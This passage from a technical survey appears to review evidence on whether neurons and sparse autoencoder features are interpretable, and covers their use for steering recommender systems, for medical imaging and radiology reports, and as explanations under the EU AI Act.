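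| When | Model | What the researchers judged | Share judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons, by automated scoring | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles, in preliminary audits | About 90% |

The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects a newer model, better tools and a different standard for what counts as understood. thezvi makes this point in *I Can See Everything* but still calls the work an important update. The comparison on GPT-2 XL is fairer because the network is the same, but the standard changed there too. Cammarata himself warns that the percentage depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing. Weak activations caused the same problem for SAE features, such as Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature.

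### Doubts about readable neurons

Some OpenAI employees called Cammarata's essay a historic moment. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic, and thezvi quotes an observer who counted Leo Gao, lead author on OpenAI's paper about SAEs for GPT-4, among those who thought it was only fine. Nanda called the essay interesting but not a significant update, and said that it defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. He told critics of his field essentially the same thing in 2025 and 2026, that partial understanding is useful but far from complete.

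Nanda also worries about completeness. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when it fires together with a neuron for socks, so correct labels for every neuron, or for every SAE feature, would not guarantee a correct account of the whole model.

Cammarata could also be right about large networks while superposition is still real in small ones, such as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. He disputes how well such cases represent the networks people actually use. Even if he is right about neurons, some SAEs would still be useful. DeepMind trained its harmful-intent probes on the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on. The individual numbers in the residual stream are not neurons, so interpreting neurons would not be enough to interpret it.

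In November 2026, Cammarata's colleagues published the technical case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They argue that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that those descriptions predict when they fire. To test sparsity, they used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks (experts). At each layer, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues used a similar number of features per token, but drew them from millions and described a different part of the model.

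testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, found the work well thought through but set it against the field's original purpose, which included anticipating harmful behaviour before anyone sees it. A description that predicts a neuron on ordinary text may not cover the unusual situations that matter most for safety.

The sparsity figures came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The pseudonymous researchers measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Because larger models have many more neurons, the largest Gemma 3 still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Each neuron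 may be easier to interpret in a larger model, but explaining one prediction means interpreting many more of them.

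## Recommender systems

In November 2024, researchers at Tsinghua University posted a study of SAEs on recommender systems, the software that chooses which films, songs or products to show each person. They and the groups that followed wanted to control the recommendations, whereas safety researchers had hoped for a complete list of a model's concepts. People who run a recommender already know most of the concepts they care about, such as genre and popularity, and want to turn them up or down, or let users do it. One good feature for a genre is useful to them even if the SAE's other features are poor, and a bad feature usually leads only to a dull suggestion.

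### Users and items as vectors

Most recommenders learn from records of what users clicked, bought or rated. Matrix factorisation, a classic design, gives every user $u$ a vector $p_u$ and every item $i$ a vector $q_i$, and predicts the user's interest in the item from the dot product $p_u \cdot q_i$. Training adjusts the vectors so that items a user chose score higher than items they didn't. A sequential recommender treats a user's history like a sentence, with each item as a token, and predicts the next item. Many of these models use the same transformer design as language models.

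Recommender models do not need information about what an item is. A film can be just an ID number, so a feature for horror films must come from patterns in who watched what. But services usually hold labels for their items, which researchers can use to name features, much as Simon and Zou used Swiss-Prot. In *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest that sparse autoencoders should suit these models because people's tastes concern kinds of things more than single items, so a short list of active concepts is a plausible description of a user. The models are also small. Wang and colleagues worked with activations of 64 numbers, compared with 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B.

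### RecSAE

Wang and colleagues placed their SAE, RecSAE, at the last point before the model compares the user with the items. RecSAE represents the user's vector with 8 active features from a dictionary of 1,024. They trained separate SAEs for four recommenders, two of them sequential, on data about groceries, films, music and local businesses.

Llama 3 8B, a small language model, wrote a description of each feature after reading five of the ten cases where the feature was strongest. Each case consisted of a user's history and the item the recommender suggested. Llama then used the description to predict the feature's strength on the other five cases and on five where the feature was inactive. A description passed if at least eight of the ten predictions were right. Between 63 and 227 distinct descriptions passed, depending on the recommender and the data. The test is lenient, since coin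 flips would pass about 56 of 1,024 features, but three recommendation experts rated 100 of the passing descriptions at an average of 3.89 out of 4 for relevance.

The features for SASRec, a widely used sequential recommender, included gluten-free baking mixes, *Star Trek* and K-pop. Some of Llama's names for features look wrong. It described one as Southern-style restaurants and bars, but the three examples that Wang and colleagues list are a Mexican restaurant, a hot-chicken restaurant and an American restaurant, all in Nashville. It described another as French-inspired fine dining, and all three examples are in Philadelphia. "Nashville" and "Philadelphia" would be simpler names, just as "Boeing 737" was for Sharma's landing-gear feature.

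For steering, they multiplied a feature's strength by −10 or 10, decoded the result and passed it to the rest of the model. They then counted how often the feature's concept appeared in the top ten recommendations, among cases where the feature was active to begin with:

| Data (SASRec) | Strength × −10 | Unchanged | Strength × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 9.3% | 30.1% | 43.2% |
| Films | 3.8% | 35.7% | 47.5% |
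| Music | 11.2% | 23.3% | 32.3% |

The rates for other concepts changed by at most half a percentage point. But multiplying has no effect on a feature that is at zero, so this method can only adjust interests the model already attributes to the user.

Wang and colleagues did not report how accurate the steered recommendations were, but they measured accuracy when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the user's vector without any edit. They used the standard score, NDCG@10, which is based on where the model ranks the last item each user chose, after that item has been withheld. Rank $r$ within the top ten earns $1/\log_2(r+1)$, so first place scores 1, third place 0.5, and anything below tenth 0. For SASRec on films, the average fell from 0.1049 to 0.0973, about 7%. On music it fell by 21% to 24% for all four recommenders, which is hard to reconcile with their description of performance as largely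 stable. This loss doesn't matter to someone who only wants to read the features, but it would affect every recommendation from a service that steers this way.

### Turning a genre up or down

In July 2025, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues at the Russian bank Sber's AI Lab studied steering more closely in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*. They trained small three-layer transformers on film ratings and music listening, then used Marks and Mueller's dictionary_learning library to train an SAE with 2,048 features on the first layer's output.

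They matched features to genres without a language model. For each feature and genre, they computed the correlation between the feature's strength on a film and whether the film has that genre, then kept the best feature for each genre. The correlation was 0.71 for horror, 0.64 for science fiction and 0.29 for crime, and averaged 0.44 across all genres. The best neurons averaged 0.20. Broad genres had the weakest matches. The horror feature was active on 89% of horror films, but the drama feature was active on only 37% of dramas. Other features had no matching genre label, including one for Japanese animation and one for films from the 1980s.

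When Klenitskiy and colleagues replaced the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, accuracy (NDCG@10) fell only from 0.100 to 0.098. But an average of 102 features were active at a time, more than the 64 numbers in the activation, so this dictionary is hardly sparse. Stronger sparsity penalties cut the number of active features to 29 and 9 and lowered NDCG@10 to 0.095 and 0.087, respectively. The researchers kept the weaker penalty because its features matched genres best.

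Researchers steered the recommendations by setting a feature to a fixed value at the latest item in the user's history. One user's recommendations were mostly action films and thrillers. Setting the science-fiction feature to 2 brought in several science-fiction films, and setting it to 5 filled the whole list with them, though many were also action films or thrillers. Another user's list was all science fiction. Setting the feature to 0 removed only some of those films, while setting it to −2 removed them all.

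They repeated this for five genres across the test users, with values from −10 to 10. The share of the chosen genre rose steadily with the value. At values between −2 and 2, NDCG@10 and the range of films recommended mostly fell by less than 10%. At values below −5 or above 5, the drops could be large.

### Popularity bias

Recommenders tend to show popular items too often, because the records they learn from are full of them. In *Opening the Black Box*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025) tried to correct this with PopSteer, which uses an SAE on SASRec's final user vector. To find the features involved, they invented users. They took each real history and replaced every item with a random popular one, then made a second copy using random unpopular items. For each feature $j$, they compared the average strength $\mu$ on the two sets, relative to the spread $\sigma$:

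$$d_j = \frac{\mu_{j,\text{pop}} - \mu_{j,\text{unpop}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{j,\text{pop}}^2 + \sigma_{j,\text{unpop}}^2)/2}}$$

A feature that averages 3 on popular histories and 1 on unpopular ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, has $d_j = 2$. PopSteer lowers features with a positive $d_j$ and raises those with a negative one. It makes larger changes to features with a larger $|d_j|$ and to those that normally vary more.

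The results below include the Gini index, which is 0 when every item gets equal exposure and approaches 1 when a few items get nearly all of it:

| | NDCG@10 | Recommendations from the unpopular group | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, no edit | 0.1166 | 49.2% | 0.749 |
| Films, 2,048 features edited | 0.1167 | 53.5% | 0.732 |
| Films, all 4,096 edited | 0.1106 | 62.4% | 0.668 |
| Music, no edit | 0.6247 | 87.2% | 0.586 |
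| Music, all 4,096 edited | 0.6036 | 91.5% | 0.483 |

On the film data, editing half the features did not reduce accuracy. The largest gains came from editing the entire dictionary, which looks more like a general shift of the user's vector than an adjustment of a few popularity features.

The choice of features matters, at least on some data. In a longer paper, *From Insight to Intervention*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) applied the same changes to randomly chosen features as a control. On film data, PopSteer recommended 56.5% of the catalogue at least five times, compared with 47.9% for the control. On Yelp restaurant data, the figures were 35.9% and 34.0%, and the control did slightly better at the strictest threshold for choosing features.

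### Steering that barely worked

Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) tried a much smaller dictionary in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*. They trained a matrix factorisation model on Amazon fashion data, which represented each item as a vector of 20 numbers, and then trained a nested SAE with 50 features on those vectors. A language model named the features from the products that activated them most, and six seemed to represent women's clothing and accessories. For 50 users, the researchers multiplied these six features by 1.5 or 0.5. Women's products made up 53% of the top 50 recommendations before the edit, 54% after strengthening and 52% after weakening.

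Alfasi and colleagues call this a controllable axis, and the share did rise gradually at higher multipliers. But one percentage point is about 25 of 2,500 recommendations. They also compared the edited lists only with unedited ones, so editing six arbitrary features might have raised the share as much. They trained the SAE on items but describe editing each user's representation, which could weaken the effect. The recommender was already weak. With the SAE's reconstructions in place, only about one in 830 of its top-ten suggestions was an item the user had chosen.

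Steering can also fail because of the recommender's design. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), a group from the Prague recommendation company Recombee and two Czech universities, propose a control panel of labelled features for users and editors. They worked with recommenders that compress a user's whole history into one vector and expand it into a score for every item, and they put the SAE in the middle. They rescale the user's feature strengths $z$ to add up to 1, then blend in the chosen feature $j$:

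$$\tilde{z} = (1 - \alpha)\,z + \alpha\, e_j$$

Here $e_j$ has a 1 for feature $j$ and zeros elsewhere. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the chosen feature gets 15% of the total weight, even if the user has shown no interest in it. For someone who liked classic Hollywood films, strengthening the "love story" feature produced recommendations for *Titanic*, but also for *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*.

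Steering with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features worked on ELSA, a simple linear recommender. With 32 active features, the SAE's reconstruction kept about 95% of ELSA's accuracy. On MultVAE, a deeper model, reconstruction reduced accuracy more, and steering with the feature that best represented each tag failed completely because many tags shared the same feature. Choosing the feature most specific to each tag helped, but the results were still worse than ELSA's. Spišák and colleagues say their findings correct over-optimistic conclusions that Wang and colleagues drew about using SAEs with any recommender.

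### Steering against filtering and reweighting

An operator can already do much of this without an SAE, by deleting horror films from a list, adding a bonus to everything tagged as science fiction, or marking down popular items. When scores are dot products and the SAE sits on the final user vector, steering is itself a kind of reweighting. Raising feature $j$ by an amount $\Delta$ moves the user's vector along the feature's direction $d_j$, so the score of item $i$ becomes

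$$(p_u + \Delta\, d_j) \cdot q_i = p_u \cdot q_i + \Delta\,(d_j \cdot q_i)$$

Each item gets a bonus that depends on how well its vector lines up with the feature. A tag-based bonus works the same way, except that $d_j \cdot q_i$ is replaced by 1 if the item has the tag and 0 if it doesn't. The SAE bonus can reach untagged films that science-fiction fans like, but with the tag bonus it is clear exactly which films are affected.

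None of these studies compared genre steering with filtering by genre tag or giving tagged items a bonus. Klenitskiy and colleagues came closest by comparing the SAE with a linear probe trained on genre labels. The probe's output matched genres much better, with an average correlation of 0.7. But for science fiction, action and fantasy, steering along the probe's direction had about the same effect as steering with the SAE feature. The SAE did worse for children's films and better for westerns. Klenitskiy and colleagues consider this promising for a method trained without labels. But they needed genre labels to find the right features, so anyone who can steer this way could also train the probe. The same objection weakened the case for SAEs in language models.

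The popularity studies compared PopSteer with simpler methods. One baseline divides each item's score by $1 + \alpha\rho_i$, where $\rho_i$ is the item's popularity relative to the most popular item. Others reorder a long list of candidates so that unpopular items appear more often. In the 2025 paper, three of these methods roughly matched PopSteer on films when accuracy was kept high, but PopSteer did better when the researchers pushed harder for equal exposure. In the 2026 paper, PopSteer had the best trade-off on films and beer reviews. On Yelp, the division formula and one reordering method made exposure more equal but lost more accuracy, while PopSteer did better when only a small loss of accuracy was allowed.

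This is the best evidence that steering an SAE can beat simpler methods in recommendation, but it does not show that the SAE is necessary. As with SAeUron, the comparison left out a simple edit to the same activations, which here would be subtracting the average difference between the two sets of invented users from each user's vector.

Spišák and colleagues argue that steering inside the model has a practical advantage. Large services first retrieve a set of candidates from the catalogue and then rank them, so adjustments after retrieval can only use those candidates. If the set contains only two David Lynch films, reranking cannot add more. Steering the retrieval model avoids this limit. An operator could also boost items with a chosen tag during retrieval, and Spišák and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

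All of these results come from records of past behaviour, which show the drawbacks of steering better than its benefits, because someone who asks for more comedies tonight wants something a log would not predict. Spišák and colleagues partly addressed this by finding, for each user, the tag that stood out most in the hidden part of the history compared with the visible part, and steering towards it. On ELSA, mild steering moved the recommendations towards that tag while keeping them relevant. There appears to be no public report of a live product that steers recommendations with SAE features and has measured how users respond, though companies may have run such tests without publishing them.

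## Medical images

A bad feature can do more harm in medicine than in a recommender system, because it could put a false finding in a patient's record. Medical specialists can judge whether a feature's name fits an image, but in most studies so far, language models have done this instead.

### Writing X-ray reports from features

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, October 2024) introduced SAE-Rad, which uses SAE features to write the findings section of a radiology report. The team trained an SAE with 49,152 features on the class tokens of Rad-DINO, a version of DINOv2 fine-tuned on chest X-rays. The 239,931 training images came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and radiologists' reports from a Boston hospital. On average, 13.6 features were active per image, and they explained 84.3% of the variance.

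The researchers named each feature by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the reports for the ten X-rays where the feature was strongest and asking what they had in common. For a new X-ray, Claude received the descriptions of the active features, weighted by strength, and combined them into a report. This method did not require training a language model to read X-rays. The team estimated the training cost at $3.25, compared with $4,000 for MAIRA-2, Microsoft's report-writing model.

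The feature names depend on what radiologists chose to write. In the team's example of the naming step, five of the ten reports mention an abnormal aorta and most mention an enlarged heart. Claude described the feature as an enlarged heart "in conjunction with" an abnormal aorta. If the feature detects only an enlarged heart, that name could add an aortic problem to the reports of patients who don't have one.

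Abdulaal and colleagues compared SAE-Rad with CheXagent, a medical model trained on far more X-rays, and with a simple method that copies the report of the most similar training image. The first score, RadFact, uses a language model to check which sentences in the generated report follow from the radiologist's report, and which sentences in the radiologist's report follow from the generated one. The second score is the average F1 across 14 standard labels for chest X-rays. The MAIRA-2 figures are the ones Microsoft published.

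| Method | RadFact | F1 on 14 standard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Report of the nearest image | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 |

The SAE probably doesn't account for all of SAE-Rad's lead over the nearest-image method. Claude's prompt also included, where available, the reason for the X-ray and up to three of the patient's earlier reports. The nearest-image method used neither. In a side test on 60 X-rays with an earlier prompt, adding this text raised the RadFact score from 32.7 to 38.5, a gain equal to most of the seven-point lead.

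One radiologist, in the third year of specialist training in Britain (ST3), then reviewed 30 reports on ten X-rays without knowing which method had produced each. The radiologist changed or deleted 76% of SAE-Rad's sentences, 80% of the nearest-image method's and 84% of CheXagent's. Errors that could seriously affect a patient's care appeared in three, five and eight sentences, respectively. These numbers are too small to rank the methods. Because the radiologist judged only finished reports, the study can't show whether the features had the right names or whether a clinician would accept them as explanations.

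### Steering a report-writing model

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft examined the internals of MAIRA-2, the company's existing model for writing radiology reports. MAIRA-2 consists of an X-ray encoder attached to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers used Marks and Mueller's dictionary_learning library to train a nested SAE with 16,384 features on the language model's middle layer.

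GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions from text alone, because the researchers doubted that it could read X-rays reliably. A language model then used each description to predict whether the feature would be active on up to 200 new examples, about half of them active. Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5. Scores between 0.5 and 0.75 are also weak evidence, since always predicting "active" would score about 0.67 on a balanced set.

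The best-described features covered several kinds of content:

- Findings, such as a twisted or calcified aorta (F1 of 0.89) and pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs (0.84).
- Medical devices, such as the placement or removal of a chest tube (0.96).
- Reporting style, such as "however" before a possible problem (0.93) and notes that someone had immediately reported a finding by telephone (0.86).

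Most SAE papers describe selected features, but Bouzid and colleagues scored nearly all of theirs, so the 1.8% looks worse than other studies' results, which may be no better.

Researchers hoped that steering could make MAIRA-2 leave out conditions it detects unreliably, describe devices in more detail, or stop inventing notes about calls to physicians. They added a feature's direction, multiplied by 10 or −10, to the activation at every token. For 7,906 X-ray studies, a language model compared the steered report with the unsteered one and scored the change in the intended concept and in everything else.

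The best feature changed only its own concept in 11.3% of reports. About 35% of reports did not change at all, and unintended changes were more common than intended ones. For several features, including the telephone feature, more than half of the reports changed in unintended ways while the intended concept hardly changed. In one example, strengthening the telephone feature added no mention of a telephone call but added a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and a second pleural effusion. The unsteered report had stated that there was no pneumothorax.

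Successful steering can be just as worrying. The pleural effusion feature changed "No pleural effusion" to "a small left pleural effusion", and the judge gave it the top score for making the intended change. This shows that the feature influences what MAIRA-2 writes about effusions, but a hospital would have no use for the edit. Suppressing a concept would be more useful, but it is harder to measure because most reports don't contain the concept.

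### Why a reworded question changes the answer

A narrower use of steering worked better in *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), which studied how often medical models contradict themselves when a question is reworded. The study tested nine models that answer questions about images, using 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 rewordings. Between 3% and 37% of rewordings flipped a yes to a no or the reverse, depending on the model and the data. A low rate was not always a good sign, because Google's MedGemma 27B flipped less often than the smaller MedGemma 4B but gave the same answer for 85% of questions when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image.

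The paper uses a ready-made dictionary from Gemma Scope 2, which DeepMind trained on a general-purpose Gemma model, to study what changes inside MedGemma 4B. It describes both MedGemma 4B and the dictionary as based on Gemma 2, but both belong to the Gemma 3 family. The files named in its appendix, `medgemma-4b-it` and `gemma-scope-2-4b-it`, are compatible, so the mistake seems to be in the description and not in the experiment.

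Google trained MedGemma further on medical data, so a dictionary made for the general model may have no features for concepts that MedGemma learned later. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that the dictionary left only 0.54% of the variance unexplained, but good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features keep their meaning in MedGemma. Their main finding is about how the question is worded, which a general-purpose dictionary is more likely to cover than a rare disease.

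One study compared the features at the last token of the two questions in 158 cases where rewording a question flipped the answer. Feature 3818 was consistently among the features that differed most. Its strength was about 280 to 386 on formal questions such as "Is there evidence of X?" and below 50 on casual ones such as "Can you see X?". It was only 68 on "Any evidence of X here?", so the feature was not simply detecting the word "evidence".

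To test whether the feature causes flips, they set its strength on the reworded question to its strength on the original one, the kind of edit Stevens and colleagues used on image patches. The edit undid an average of 45% of the shift between yes and no and restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. It changed almost nothing on 158 other questions whose answers had not flipped.

Finally, they set the feature to zero for every question. They compared this with two alternatives, removing an unrelated feature of similar strength and rewriting every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?":

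| Change to MedGemma 4B | Questions with a flipped answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Unrelated feature set to zero | 15.4% | 78.1% |
| Questions rewritten to a template | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Template and feature 3818 together | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Setting the feature to zero prevented more flips than the template did, but it also reduced accuracy about twice as much. The template works with any model and needs no SAE. Even so, this is one of the better practical results for SAEs, because the feature gave a testable explanation of a puzzling behaviour. DeepMind's team still expected SAEs to help with this kind of debugging.

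The explanation that formal wording makes MedGemma more cautious, turning a yes into a no, is incomplete, because one of the paper's five examples goes the other way. MedGemma answered no to "Does this show atelectasis?" and yes to "Is there evidence of lung collapse?". The second question is also ambiguous, because "lung collapse" can mean either atelectasis, where part of the lung loses its air, or a pneumothorax. In the researchers' template, "collapsed lung" means pneumothorax. Language models wrote and checked the rewordings, and Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that formal human review would strengthen them. No clinicians judged feature 3818, though its name concerns phrasing and so takes less medical expertise to check than most.

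### X-ray encoders and body scans

The other radiology studies examined image encoders, as researchers had done with CLIP and DINOv2. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied an SAE to MedCLIP, which was trained on chest X-rays and their reports. The SAE expanded activations of 512 numbers into 8,192 features, 30% of which were dead. MedGemma named each feature from the images that activated it most strongly, and was then tested on whether it could pick out the matching images from a mixed set using only the name.

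After removing duplicate names, Renzulli and colleagues found 21 features whose names were at least 70% accurate, with a best of 82%, compared with only two of MedCLIP's original neurons. The SAE has 16 times as many features as MedCLIP has neurons, so it would be expected to have more accurate names, but it also had a higher proportion of features at the top of the range. Accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the names among the features. However, the 21 names overlap heavily, with nine mentioning edema (fluid in the lungs) and two describing a normal X-ray. MedGemma both wrote and checked the names, so it could be consistently wrong about a condition without lowering the score. The researchers write that medical experts still need to validate the features.

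Wesp, Holland and colleagues at Stanford extended the method to CT and MRI scans of the whole body, which don't come with a report for each image. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), they used 909,873 image slices from 1,844 scans. They trained nested SAEs on two encoders, BiomedParse, which was built for medical images, and DINOv3, which was not. They used a copy of BiomedParse with random weights as a control.

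The SAEs explained up to 94.1% of the variance for BiomedParse and up to 84.1% for DINOv3. They explained up to 91.5% for the random copy, more than any SAE did for DINOv3, even though the copy's activations reflect no training. A high share of variance explained therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found anything medically meaningful.

Their other headline figure is that ten features recover up to 87.8% of "downstream performance". The task is to classify the anatomy in a slice, and the figure compares a classifier that uses ten SAE features with one that uses all 1,536 numbers in BiomedParse's activation. The full classifier had an area under the ROC curve of 0.907. If the recovery figure is a simple ratio, the ten features scored about

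$$0.878 \times 0.907 \approx 0.80$$

On this scale, guessing would already recover $0.5/0.907 \approx 55\%$, and the SAEs trained on the random copy, which scored 0.606 to 0.651, would recover 67% to 72%. Counting only the improvement over chance, ten features keep about 73% of what the full activation provides:

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.5}{0.907 - 0.5} \approx 0.73$$

Even with all its features, the best SAE recovered only 90.2% of the original activations' classification performance for BiomedParse and 93.0% for DINOv3. As in the language-model experiments, the original activations are the better choice for someone who only wants an accurate classifier. The scans also cover only normal anatomy and leave out the diseases a radiologist would most want explained.

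Wesp and colleagues used labels for 121 organs to score how coherent each feature is. For the ten slices where a feature is strongest, they measured how much the sets of visible organs overlap ($C$) and how far the slices concentrate on a few organs ($S$), then multiplied the two. If all ten slices show the same four organs, $C$ is 1 and $S$ is $1 - \ln 4/\ln 121 \approx 0.71$, so the feature scores 0.71. The best DINOv3 dictionary averaged 0.714 on its top ten features, compared with 0.394 for BiomedParse and 0.202 for the random copy. However, a feature could score well even if its ten strongest slices all came from one patient, because each scan contributed about 490 slices on average and neighbouring slices show nearly the same organs.

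MedGemma described each of the 100 highest-scoring features of each encoder, and a separate run of MedGemma then chose between that description and four taken from other features. It chose correctly for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, while random guessing would get about 20 right. The wrong options were picked at random, so many probably described another part of the body, which makes the test fairly easy. No clinicians took part, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step. They also searched for images using a written request for abdominal CT scans of an elderly patient. The search returned abdominal CT scans with the DINOv3 features and chest images with the BiomedParse features, but this was a single query.

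### Tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer and other diseases from stained slices of tissue, and several companies and hospitals have trained foundation models on images of these slices. In 2024 Nhat Le and colleagues trained an SAE on one of these models. According to *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026), they linked some features to the number of cells in the tissue and found no such link in a model trained on natural images. This comparison suggests that the features reflect what the model learned from pathology, as the shuffled-weights control suggested for Simon and Zou's protein features. Bouzid and colleagues describe the checks on the concepts from Le's SAE as qualitative.

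The benchmark also describes later work in which pathologists interpreted SAE features of Virchow2, another pathology model, and used them to audit and steer it. This is the only medical study here in which specialists are known to have interpreted the features.

The benchmark's own method, BioScore, compares each feature with the types of cell in the same piece of tissue, as identified by laboratory measurements of gene activity, so it needs neither pathologists nor language models. A feature scores lower if it is also active on other kinds of cell, and the scores can be used to rank pathology models. Gene activity gives pathology a reference that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the image, similar to what Swiss-Prot gave protein research. It can confirm that a feature represents a type of cell, but not that a feature represents a pattern in how cells are arranged. In *SCALE* (2026),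 researchers addressed such patterns by training an SAE with 12,288 features on a pathology model's activations for small tiles of cancer tissue and treating every feature as a candidate concept of tissue structure.

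## Sparse autoencoders as explanations for clinicians and regulators

Some medical researchers now want to show SAE features to doctors and auditors as the reasons for a model's decisions. A doctor with a patient waiting can't run another experiment to correct a misread feature, as an interpretability researcher can, so the explanation has to be right the first time.

### From inspecting a model to explaining a decision

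In their study of body scans, Wesp and colleagues point out that physicians have to justify their decisions and document their reasoning. They conclude that SAEs offer a path to medical AI whose predictions can be "inspected, communicated, and trusted in clinical practice." Safety researchers also wanted to inspect models, but doctors can use features to communicate and trust a prediction only if those features explain that particular prediction. The study didn't test whether they do, and it involved no clinicians or diagnoses.

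Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) make a fuller case in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a review for medical readers. In their main example, a language model concludes that a patient has acute heart failure. An SAE on one of its layers shows active features for fluid in the lung tissue, an enlarged heart and Xarelto, a blood thinner. They write that the output can become more meaningful if features for a raised blood marker and weak pumping on an ultrasound are also active. They suggest showing the most important features in the patient's electronic record, as a flowchart or a written explanation. They also want researchers to explore letting physicians strengthen features that match their own treatment preferences.

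Metzger and colleagues call SAEs "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools" and warn against treating features from several layers as a faithful reconstruction of the model's reasoning. The flowchart works against these warnings, because a doctor who sees clinical concepts leading to a recommendation will naturally take them for the model's reasons. In the heart-failure example, every feature could be active because the patient's chart mentions the corresponding finding. A model that read the chart but reached its conclusion for an unrelated reason could produce the same list of features.

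Other reviews are more reserved. *Bridging trust and performance in intelligent systems* calls SAEs an important advance, but also resource-intensive, difficult to generalise across model designs and hard to explain to clinicians. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* describes a shift from heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, towards studying a model's internal workings, and notes that interpretations of those workings are difficult to validate.

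Researchers have also proposed SAE explanations for medical coding, in which hospitals assign standard codes to diagnoses and treatments. Insurers use the codes to decide what to pay, so an auditor may ask why a model chose a particular code. The usual explanation highlights the words the model weighted most heavily. In *Beyond Label Attention* (2024), Wu, Wu and Sun applied SAEs to this problem. According to Metzger and colleagues, the usual method highlighted irrelevant words, and the SAE explanations were better grounded in the model's workings.

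### The dispute over explaining opaque models

In 2019, before SAEs reached medicine, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people who make high-stakes decisions to use models that are interpretable by design instead of explaining black boxes. She argued that an explanation that always matched the black box would amount to the same model, so a simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. She also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that US courts use.

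In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called explainable AI a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. A heat map on a chest X-ray may highlight a region without showing whether the model responded to a sign of pneumonia or to something harmless in the same place. Doctors may assume the model relied on what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough testing, including on patients from other hospitals, and advised against making explanations a condition of clinical use. They still thought explanation methods could help people find general problems in a model.

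Testing shows how often a model is right, but a doctor needs to know whether it is right about a particular patient. An explanation helps with this only if it is reliable for that patient. The philosopher Alex John London also argued in 2019 that medicine often does without such explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it worked.

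SAEs answer part of the objection to heat maps, because a feature can indicate what the model detected as well as where. They answer less of Rudin's objection, because although a feature's strength is computed directly from the model's activation, its name and the explanation of how it relates to the decision are still approximations. The review *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* takes a position close to Rudin's. It warns that explanations added after training can be unstable or misleading, and suggests that models designed for interpretability, including sparse networks, may be more reliable.

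Researchers can also build an SAE into a classifier. In the one that Rao and colleagues made from CLIP features, the final decision is a weighted sum of feature strengths, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each feature contributed. The network that computes the strengths remains opaque, and the names given to the features can still be wrong.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices (Annex I) and uses such as credit scoring (Annex III). Under the main transparency duty, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, companies must make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system’s output and use it appropriately." Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals and banks.

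The system's instructions must cover its accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable," its ability to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output." The words "where applicable" suggest that a company has to describe any explanation tool the system has, but doesn't have to build one. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explainability techniques among the practices that help companies comply. These techniques could include SAEs or much simpler tools.

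People affected by a decision have a separate right under Article 86. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes it as a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken." The explanation concerns the decision as a whole, so a bank might describe what its staff did with a credit score. The right covers most Annex III systems but not Annex I ones, so a patient whose scan was misread by a diagnostic device would generally have to rely on other laws.

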